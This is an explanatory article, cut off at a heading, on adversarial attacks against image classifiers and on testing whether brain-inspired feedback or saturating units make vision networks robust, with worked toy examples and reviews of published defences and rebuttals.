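# Recurrent feedback, brain-like vision models and resistance to adversarial attack

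## Adversarial attacks, feedback in vision, and how a robustness claim is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Changes too small for a person to notice can reduce an image classifier's accuracy from above 90% to zero. Researchers have known of the effect in deep neural networks since 2013 and have reduced it, but nobody has eliminated it.

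People easily recognize most adversarial images, so one proposed defense is to build classifiers that work more like the visual brain. Standard classifiers are feedforward, meaning that activity passes through a stack of layers once, from the pixels to an answer. The visual cortex also has connections from higher areas to lower ones, which carry what neuroscientists call feedback. If feedback helps the brain disregard small disturbances, adding it to an artificial network might make that network robust too.

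Experiments are needed to determine whether feedback makes a vision model more resistant to adversarial attack, but their results are hard to interpret because a model can appear robust when it is not.

### What the attacker may do

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defender to begin with a threat model, which defines what the defence should be robust to by stating the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker usually wants to cause any wrong answer, or a particular one in a targeted attack.

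The attacker's capability is limited by a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. Under the L∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Under the L2 norm, ε caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Neither norm matches what people notice, and real attackers need not stay within such limits. Carlini and colleagues still defend these budgets because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

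A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates an adversarial example using one model and applies it to another. This works surprisingly often, even between networks with different architectures and training data. Carlini and colleagues want the white-box setting to be the standard, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

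They also want adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for the defence under test, including its loops, randomness and non-differentiable parts. Attacks tuned on ordinary networks may well work poorly on networks with feedback.

Given a threat model, measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. True robust accuracy is the share it would classify correctly under the worst perturbation within that budget, which nobody can compute for most networks. An attack finds only some of the adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

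How does the attacker search? Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the network, x the image, y its true label, and ∇ₓL the gradient, which gives the direction in pixel space that raises the loss fastest. Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2014, argued that such small changes are enough because networks behave in a largely linear way, and in a linear model small changes add up. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each value enters some class score with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, an ε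 of 8/255 lets the attacker move that score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

The step size is α, and Proj moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. A serious test usually begins with PGD rather than FGSM. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, and that many defences stop it almost perfectly while remaining open to other attacks.

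### Feedback in the primate ventral stream

Primates recognise objects mainly with the ventral stream, a series of cortical areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes responses in IT as distinguishing one object from another while tolerating changes of position, size, pose and background. Humans and macaques can recognise objects accurately despite such changes when they see a picture for less than 100 milliseconds.

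Feedforward connections carry activity up this series. Lateral connections link neurons within one area, so the area's earlier activity feeds into its later activity. Top-down connections carry activity from a higher area to a lower one. The term "recurrence" covers both lateral and top-down connections. According to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, almost every cortical area that receives connections from another area sends connections back.

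Anatomy alone does not show what the return connections do, and they may do little when the picture is clear. *Beyond core object recognition* cites behavioural, neural and modelling studies indicating that a single forward sweep is largely enough to recognise an object quickly, even when its position, scale and rotation vary. The case for recurrence rests on harder pictures, in which the object is partly covered, partly deleted or crowded by other things.

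Some of that case comes from timing. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* notes that IT responses keep changing while the picture stays still. A single forward pass would not obviously produce this. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they viewed images in very fast succession. When viewing times were shorter, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, but information about the object's category peaked later in high-level cortex. The natural interpretation is that shortening the first wave leaves more processing to recurrent activity, which takes time.

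Experimenters can also interfere with the later activity through backward masking, in which they show a second image right after the first. This should disrupt recurrent processing more than the initial sweep. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites a task in which people judged whether a picture contained an animal, and masking had a greater effect when the animal was further away. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports human recordings in which the effects of recurrence appear first in early visual cortex and then in an object-selective area, where the features shift from medium to high complexity.

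In *Evidence That Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution*, Kar and colleagues (2019) collected images that primates recognised and feedforward networks got wrong, and recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys. The object's identity became readable in IT later for these images than for images the networks also recognised.

This evidence is only indirect support for the idea that feedback protects against adversarial attack. The hard images in these experiments are occluded, degraded or cluttered, and have lost information that context might help to restore, whereas an adversarial image has lost almost none, since a person can still see what it shows. An "early" response may also not be purely feedforward, because feedback can reach the next lower area in as little as 10 milliseconds. Finally, the argument depends on primate vision being robust to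 adversarial attacks, which some experiments put in doubt.

### The pull-back hypothesis, and a loop small enough to solve

Still, feedback might help by correcting the activity that an attack distorts. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the activity they produce inside a network fills only a tiny part of the space of possible activity. An adversarial perturbation pushes the activity away from this natural region. Higher layers, which already encode a rough estimate of what the object is, would send down the sort of activity that a natural image of that object produces. This would move the perturbed representation back towards the natural region, so the classifier receives a cleaner version.

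This can be tested on a model small enough to solve by hand. Let the representation h consist of two numbers, and suppose that for natural images the second number is always zero. Let P be the projection onto this natural-image subspace, so that it keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. Feedback is then the loop

h ← h + η(Ph − h)

Each pass leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by 1 − η. With η = 0.5, five passes shrink the part of h outside the subspace to 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 of its original size. The loop does not change a clean image. So far, it behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

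Suppose a classifier computes a score from h with weights w = (1, 3). It is easy to attack because it is three times as sensitive to the direction in which natural images never vary as to the direction in which they do. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the score most by pushing along w, which changes it by ε√(1² + 3²), or about 3.16ε.

With the loop switched on, the score depends on the input through the weights (1, 3 × 0.03125), or about (1, 0.094). The result of a robustness test now depends on how the tester computes the attack. If the tester computes it on the network without the loop and then applies it to the network with the loop, the perturbation still points along (1, 3), the loop removes most of it, and the score moves by 0.41ε. If the tester instead unrolls the loop, writing the five passes as five ordinary layers and taking the gradient through all of them, the perturbation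 points along (1, 0.094) and the score moves by 1.00ε.

| Network under attack | Where the tester computes the attack | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | On the same network | 3.16ε |
| With the loop | On the network without the loop | 0.41ε |
| With the loop | Through the loop | 1.00ε |

The loop makes the attacker's best shift about three times smaller. A tester who ignored the loop would report that it makes the shift almost eight times smaller, overstating the gain about 2.5 times. This could be an honest mistake, since the tester ran a white-box attack with gradients that were correct for the network without the loop.

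More passes would not help, because the remaining attack lies almost entirely inside the natural-image subspace, where the projection has nothing to remove. The gain is real, but it comes from suppressing a direction that the classifier should never have relied on. It is also hard to credit to feedback, because five passes of this loop multiply the second number by 0.03125, and one fixed linear layer could do the same.

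Real feedback networks are nonlinear, and the natural activity they pull towards depends on the image and the network's current guess, so no single fixed layer could copy their effect. If an attack has already changed the guess in the higher layers, feedback will pull the representation towards natural images of the wrong class, a failure that cannot occur in the toy model. Testing a claim that feedback improves robustness therefore requires, at a minimum, an attack through the feedback loop and a comparison with a feedforward network of similar size and training.

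Defences without feedback have already tried the idea of returning to natural images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested two of them. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to replace each incoming image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. An attack on the complete system left 9%. Defense-GAN projects each image onto the set of images that its generator can produce, and here Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples inside that very set. A perfect projection would leave those untouched. (The real projection was imperfect, which made the defence harder to beat: their attack on handwritten digits succeeded 45% of the time.)

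### When gradients mislead

In the toy loop, the small gradient in the second direction is accurate, because the score hardly depends on that direction any more. In gradient masking, by contrast, the gradient is small or points the wrong way even though a successful adversarial example lies close by. Gradient attacks then fail, which makes the model look robust.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

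Shattered gradients come from operations that are non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They leave the network unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they replace the problematic operation with a smooth function that approximates it. If the operation only cleans up the image slightly, they can use the identity function. A network with thermometer encoding and ordinary training kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack with perturbations of up to 0.031, but 0% under an attack using BPDA.

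Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If the network drops neurons at random, the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the standard remedy, which is to average over n independent draws rᵢ of the randomness:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one randomised defence to 0% by averaging gradients over as few as ten draws and fixing a numerical fault.

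Vanishing and exploding gradients matter most for feedback. They often arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Unrolling this loop gives a very deep network, whose gradient is a product with one factor for each pass. Twenty factors of 0.5 multiply to about one millionth and twenty factors of 1.5 to more than 3,000, and gradients that small or that large are of little use to an attacker.

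An attacker can usually unroll a loop of a few passes and differentiate through it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, attacking the whole of any defence that is differentiable from end to end. For longer loops, the attacker can replace the loop's gradient with a substitute. This method broke PixelDefend, whose designers had dismissed an end-to-end attack because they expected gradients to vanish and the attack to require too much computation. The attacker can also change variables so that the search covers only images the loop leaves unchanged, which removes the loop from the derivative.

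How would a reader notice masking in somebody else's results? Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring the attacker more success.

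All five describe something that should be impossible. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attacker does better, the extra information must be misleading. For example, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) seemed to keep 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. Black-box transfer attacks from another model reduced this to 67%, which should have raised suspicion. BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

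A defence that shows these signs has a problem, but one that shows none of them may still be flawed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise, even though the signs do not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues give much the same warning about their own, longer checklist.

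A defence is not necessarily robust because its paper includes an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such an attack. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using existing techniques and attacks simpler than those in the original papers. The original evaluations often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They leave open whether the ideas behind the thirteen defences have value, but conclude that a claim for any of them needs a stronger test.

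### AutoAttack and the current yardstick

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams will not build the same one. A fixed test at least lets researchers compare defences. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size, which users have to choose and often choose badly, and to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of its chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause this, which stops PGD from working without changing any of the network's decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradients were zero almost everywhere, and Croce and Hein showed that dividing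 the class scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

Their Auto-PGD begins with steps of twice the budget, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. It can also use a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, where z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ are the class scores in descending order and z_y is the score of the true class:

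DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all scores by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick with the large constant no longer works. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, then FAB, a white-box attack of a different design, and Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries instead of gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly always lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

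Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should be treated as one. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also lists a lower figure where a better attack exists. One entry, closely related to feedback, takes an adversarially trained network and adds a block that settles towards a stable state. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on adversarial examples made using the network without the block. That network scores 66.56% on its own. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence by much more.

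The leaderboard's upper ranks belong to adversarial training, which solves

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The goal is to find the weights θ that give the lowest average loss when an attacker picks the worst perturbation δ for each image. That perturbation cannot be computed exactly, so each training step approximates it with a short PGD attack. The method takes a lot of computation and is not based on biology. In the 2018 case study, it was the only approach whose robustness claims held up, both in its original form and in one close variant.

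As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A standard, undefended network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The 2018 model from Madry and colleagues, who introduced adversarial training with PGD, scores 44.04% under attack.

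*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, for the most robust model, a version of the Bartoldson network with an extra operator named MeanSparse. Under Auto-PGD with BPDA, the model's score falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, so MeanSparse improved the AutoAttack score without improving robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues set the current record for robust accuracy in 2024, using 300 million synthetic images to train a classifier for ten kinds of small picture. They extrapolate that robust accuracy would rise slowly to a plateau near 90%, and that getting there would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's large processors. Some of the remaining 10% may be unreachable in principle. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong, GPT-4 classified them as well, and the team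 judged that 727 no longer showed the original object. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. This doesn't measure human robustness, because only three people looked at the images and the attacks were aimed at the network, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target when attacks can change images this much.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained at this budget were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks of the same or a related architecture.

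This benchmark applies only to this dataset and this budget, so a feedback network that keeps 70% of its accuracy at 2/255, or on handwritten digits, has not come close to the record. Training matters just as much. A network with feedback and ordinary training should be compared with the undefended model, which scores 0.0%, and keeping even 20% under a proper adaptive attack would be a real effect of its design.

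## Saturating networks: an early brain-inspired defence and its rebuttal

One of the first defences modelled on the brain used no feedback. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from dendrites, the branched fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. A dendrite's response can be strongly nonlinear, almost flat over one range of input and steep over another.

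Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are easy to attack because they behave almost linearly. If so, networks built from strongly nonlinear units might be harder to attack. Akhtar and Mian (2018) interpret the defence this way in their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

### Training a network to stay flat

Each hidden unit of a network computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), rises from 0 to 1 and is steep only in the middle. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. A unit is saturated when its sum falls where the function is flat, so that a small change in the sum hardly changes the output.

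Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ (penalty on each hidden unit)

The penalty pushes sigmoid units towards 0 or 1 and ReLU units towards 0. Its strength, λ, changes gradually during training. For a sigmoid, the slope σ(a)(1 − σ(a)) would serve as the penalty, because it is 0.25 in the middle and falls towards zero at both ends. For a ReLU, the unit's output would work. Training uses no adversarial examples, so the method avoids the main computational burden of adversarial training.

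The experiments used only MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The basic attack was FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nayebi and Ganguli reported that saturated networks classified the attacked images more accurately than adversarially trained networks did, and called the result state of the art.

They also ran targeted attacks of many steps. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size, they could fool an ordinary network, usually within ten steps. Adam failed to fool the saturated network in several cases, even after 30 million steps in the most extreme one. They then tried L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. It always fooled the ordinary network, usually in one or two steps, but in most cases it had not fooled the saturated network after 1,000 steps.

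Nayebi and Ganguli offered two explanations. The first is geometric. They measured how far the network's output probabilities move when the image moves a little, using

dl = √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ dxᵢ dxⱼ), with G = Jᵀ F J and Fᵢⱼ = pᵢδᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ

Here dx is the change to the image, J holds the derivative of each class score with respect to each pixel, p is the vector of class probabilities, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. They gradually blended a digit of one class into a digit of another, computing dl along the way. dl varied smoothly in an ordinary network, but in a saturated network it stayed near zero, then peaked sharply where the answer switched. At that point the saturated network was sensitive to only one direction in the image rather than several.

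The second explanation concerns the weights, which in saturated networks had high kurtosis: most lay near zero and a few were very large. Connection strengths in the brain have a similar distribution. Suppose a linear classifier compares an image with two prototypes, w₁ and w₂, which are at right angles to each other, and picks whichever gives the larger product with the image. If the image is w₁ itself, an L∞ attack succeeds only when its budget exceeds

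ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

If prototypes of length 1 have 10,000 entries, each either 0.01 or −0.01, the denominator is 100 and the attacker needs a budget of 0.01. If each prototype instead has 100 entries of 0.1, at positions the prototypes don't share, and zeros elsewhere, the denominator is 20 and the attacker needs 0.05. In simulations with 20,000 entries, Nayebi and Ganguli measured the required budget relative to the typical size of an image value. It was almost 40% higher for heavy-tailed weights than for Gaussian ones, and up to 300% higher for weights sampled from a saturated network than for weights from an ordinary one.

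### A saturated sigmoid with no gradient

Flatness might protect a network, or it might only mask its gradients. A single unit is enough to show the difference.

Let the image be one grey value x between 0 and 1, and let the unit output the probability that the image is bright:

p = σ(2000(x − 0.5))

At x = 0.6 the sum inside the sigmoid is 200, and p differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. The loss for the correct label is −log p, and its derivative with respect to x is −2000(1 − p), or about −3 × 10⁻⁸⁴. Because the derivative is negative, making the image darker increases the loss. FGSM uses only the derivative's sign, so with exact arithmetic the attack would work however small the derivative was.

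The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The derivative is smaller than this, so the computer rounds it to zero. Its sign is then also zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. The tester records a correct answer under attack with a budget of 0.25.

Yet any x below 0.5 fools the unit, so the attacker needs to darken the image by only slightly more than 0.1, less than half the budget.

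The remedy is to compute the gradient on a copy of the unit in which the sum inside the sigmoid is divided by 20. At x = 0.6 the sum is now 10, and the output is 0.99995, still almost 1. The derivative is −100 × 0.000045, or about −0.005, which a computer handles easily. FGSM uses its sign to move the image to x = 0.35. In the original unit, that image gives a sum of −300 and an output of almost 0, which means "dark". The attacker uses the copy only to find the direction and leaves the unit under test unchanged.

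### What Brendel and Bethge found

Brendel and Bethge made this argument in April 2017, the month after the original paper, in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They did not have access to the original code, so they trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty. They first reproduced the apparent robustness, then looked at the gradients.

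In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The remaining entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's. For 97.9% of the images the entire gradient was zero, so FGSM changed no pixels. On the other 2.1%, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient with the gain of the sigmoids turned down, and tested the resulting images on the original network at full gain. In the ReLU network, the problem lay in the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities, so they scaled down the last layer's activations while computing the gradient.

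| Network | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid | Saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU | Saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The saturated sigmoid network did no better than the ordinary one. The saturated ReLU network kept 8.4% against 0.2%, which could be a small real gain. But FGSM is a weak attack, and a few more steps might have removed the difference.

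They also varied the gain used to compute the gradient. When the gain was below one thousandth of its original value, the attack was highly successful. As the gain rose, more of the gradient's entries became zero and the success rate fell. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since the network under attack was the same throughout.

### How much of the original claim survives

The rebuttal removes the main evidence for robustness, the high accuracy under FGSM, but strictly only for Brendel and Bethge's copies of the networks. They acknowledged that the original networks might differ in some unintended way, and concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. This conclusion rightly places the burden of proof on the defence.

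They did not rerun the attacks with Adam and L-BFGS, and zero gradients do not fully explain those results. The image kept changing during the 30 million steps, so the gradient cannot have been zero throughout. A targeted attack also avoids vanishing gradients at the softmax. If the network is certain that a digit is a 3 and the attacker wants a 7, the derivative of the loss is 1 for the score of "3" and −1 for the score of "7". These are the largest possible magnitudes, so any flatness must come from the hidden layers.

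Even so, these runs are poor evidence of robustness. In one of them, Adam failed to make the network classify a 3 as a 7, although the attack had no stated limit on how much it could change the image. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can draw a 7. Nayebi and Ganguli's own geometric analysis included a blend from a 3 to a 7, and the saturated network's answer switched along the way. Images that it classified as a 7 therefore lay on a straight line from a 3, yet a very long gradient search found none. The failure of an unlimited attack is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed the following year.

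The geometric analysis may well describe the networks correctly, but flatness around an image is a poor guide to the distance to the nearest wrong answer. The unit in the example above is perfectly flat at 0.6 but gives the wrong answer at 0.49. The measure is also uninformative when one class has a probability of 1 and the others 0, because every entry of F is then zero, which makes dl zero regardless of the rest of the network. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which can stop PGD, would therefore also make any network look flat with sharp peaks.

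Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes a similar objection to CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness by sampling gradients near an image instead of running an attack. A staircase function with 255 steps, placed in front of a vulnerable network, barely alters the image but has zero slope almost everywhere, so the network gets a CLEVER score that indicates high robustness. Goodfellow cites Brendel and Bethge's result as an earlier case of saturated sigmoids distorting a test's result in this way.

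The formula for linear classifiers is correct, and the rebuttal does not challenge it, but it is less clear that the formula explains anything about trained networks. It uses the prototype itself as the image, so making the weights sparse also makes the image sparse, whereas a real classifier's images do not change with its weights. Brendel and Bethge's copies also had weights with high kurtosis, but these did not protect the sigmoid network enough to stop it falling to 1.7%.

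No one tested the biological premise that nonlinear dendrites help a brain resist small disturbances. The experiments show only that imitating such dendrites in this way did not protect a network.

Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply. Akhtar and Mian describe both papers and mention none.

### The same fault before and since

The same problem had arisen before 2017 in defensive distillation, a defence with no biological motive. It trains a network with its class scores divided by a constant T, then removes the division when the network is used. Training with T = 100 raised the average total size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the gradients of the output vanished, so they divided the scores by T again while computing the attack. With this and two smaller changes, their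 targeted attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, compared with 0.45% for the earlier attack. Nayebi and Ganguli cited the distillation defence but not this attack, which had appeared eight months before their paper.

A network can saturate even if nobody designed it to resist attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary classifiers trained to tell whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one mark, a network produced scores of 49.2 and −48.6, which 32-bit arithmetic turned into probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient was zero. Under Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, this type of network seemed to keep 16.8% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget should make the attack more effective. With a loss based on the difference between the two scores, accuracy was 0% at both budgets.

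Such losses are now standard, and the one that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack would probably have exposed the saturated ReLU network's vulnerability. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) derives the scaling factor that minimises the rounding error. But a better loss fixes only the zero gradients that arise at the network's output. In the sigmoid network, they can arise in the hidden layers, through which the gradient of any loss must pass. A tester would have to soften those units too, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

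Fontana (2021), in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*, argues that the original defence failed because nothing limited the weights. With large weights, a modest change in the input moves a unit from one flat end of the sigmoid to the other, as in the example above. To make the units less steep, Fontana fixes the sum of each unit's positive weights at 1 and caps the negative ones. He also adds a saturation term and other measures. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, this network kept 76.9% accuracy under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while an ordinary network kept 0.2% under FGSM.

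These figures look more credible than the 2017 ones, because the iterative attack lowers accuracy more than the single-step attack does, and accuracy falls steadily as the attack budget grows. The limit on the weights is also a reason to expect some real robustness. But the network still uses steep sigmoids and a term that rewards saturation, and Fontana did not report an attack with the gradient computed at reduced gain.

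## CNN-F: generative feedback added to an image classifier

CNN-F, short for "convolutional neural network with feedback", adds top-down connections, modeled on those in the brain, to a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN is the standard kind of image classifier, in which each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below.

The Bayesian brain hypothesis motivated *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020). The hypothesis holds that the brain has an internal model of how objects produce sensory input and uses it to revise its beliefs about what is in front of it. If an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a boot "sandal", a system that generates a picture from its own answer could detect that a sandal doesn't match the input and correct the label. Predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the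 layer below and receives the errors, is a better-known version of the same idea.

An earlier workshop paper, *Brain-Inspired Robust Vision Using Convolutional Neural Networks with Feedback* (Huang and colleagues, 2019), described the loop as approximate loopy belief propagation, a method in which the parts of a probabilistic model exchange messages to improve their estimates. It reported that CNN-F handled pixel noise, occlusion and blur better than a plain CNN. Unlike adversarial changes, these corruptions remove information from the image, so the results are weak evidence about attacks.

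### Three estimates that must agree

CNN-F works with three quantities. The label y is the class. The features h are the activity after the first k layers, or the pixels if k is 0. The latent variables z hold details that the label leaves out, such as where each edge lies in the picture, so that the label "boot" can generate different boots.

Given a probability model p of all three, Huang and colleagues call a set of estimates self-consistent if each is the most probable value given the other two:

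ŷ = argmax p(y | ĥ, ẑ)

ĥ = argmax p(h | ŷ, ẑ)

ẑ = argmax p(z | ĥ, ŷ)

They expect the first forward pass to satisfy these conditions when the image is easy. A perturbed image would violate them, and the network would need feedback to bring the estimates into agreement. This would fit the finding in monkeys that the identity of hard images becomes readable later than that of easy ones.

None of the three conditions involves the image itself, so a sandal label with sandal features is self-consistent even if the image shows a boot. Huang and colleagues therefore also want ĥ to stay close to h, the features that the image produced. If the image constrains the loop too weakly, feedback can confirm a wrong first answer instead of correcting it.

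### Running the classifier backwards

The probability model is the deconvolutional generative model (DGM), which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2018. It has the same layers as the CNN but runs from the label down towards the image:

g(ℓ−1) = W(ℓ)ᵀ (z(ℓ) ⊙ g(ℓ))

Here g(ℓ) is the generated activity at layer ℓ, W(ℓ)ᵀ is the transpose of the classifier's weights, and z(ℓ) is a mask of zeros and ones. ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask selects which parts of the generated activity reach the layer below. At layer k, the model adds Gaussian noise to g(k) to obtain the features, so the most probable features are g(k).

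Bayes' rule gives the most probable label. If every label is equally likely and the masks are fixed,

log p(y | h, z) = −‖h − g(k)‖² / 2σ² + bias terms + constant

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Expanding the square gives ‖h‖², which is the same for every label, ‖g(k)‖², which Huang and colleagues assume to be constant, and the product of h with g(k). Apart from the bias terms, only the product separates the labels. With a single layer, g(k) = Wᵀy, and

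(Wᵀy) · h = y · (Wh)

The right-hand side is the ordinary class score, so comparing the features with what each label would generate ranks the labels in the same order as running the classifier forwards. The argument extends to many layers if both directions use the same masks and a normalising factor stays constant. Huang and colleagues divide each layer's activity by its L2 norm, which they call instance normalisation, to make the assumption about ‖g(k)‖² roughly true.

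What remains is to choose the masks. The most probable mask keeps an entry where the forward activity f and the generated activity g have the same sign. An ordinary ReLU cannot do this, because it removes every negative value. Huang and colleagues replace it, and the max-pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small patch, with versions that depend on the feedback:

AdaReLU(f) = ReLU(f) if g ≥ 0, and ReLU(−f) if g < 0

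AdaPool(f) = MaxPool(f) if g ≥ 0, and −MaxPool(−f) if g < 0

If f is −2 and g is −1, an ordinary ReLU outputs 0, but AdaReLU outputs 2. AdaPool keeps the largest value in a patch where the feedback is positive and the smallest where it is negative. (The proof multiplies f by its mask, which would give −2 in the AdaReLU example. The printed definition flips the sign, so the theorem does not exactly cover the network as defined.)

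The theorem shows that a CNN with these units can be interpreted as the classifier corresponding to a particular generator, the DGM. It does not guarantee robustness to attacks on real images, which the DGM did not generate.

### One iteration on a perturbed image

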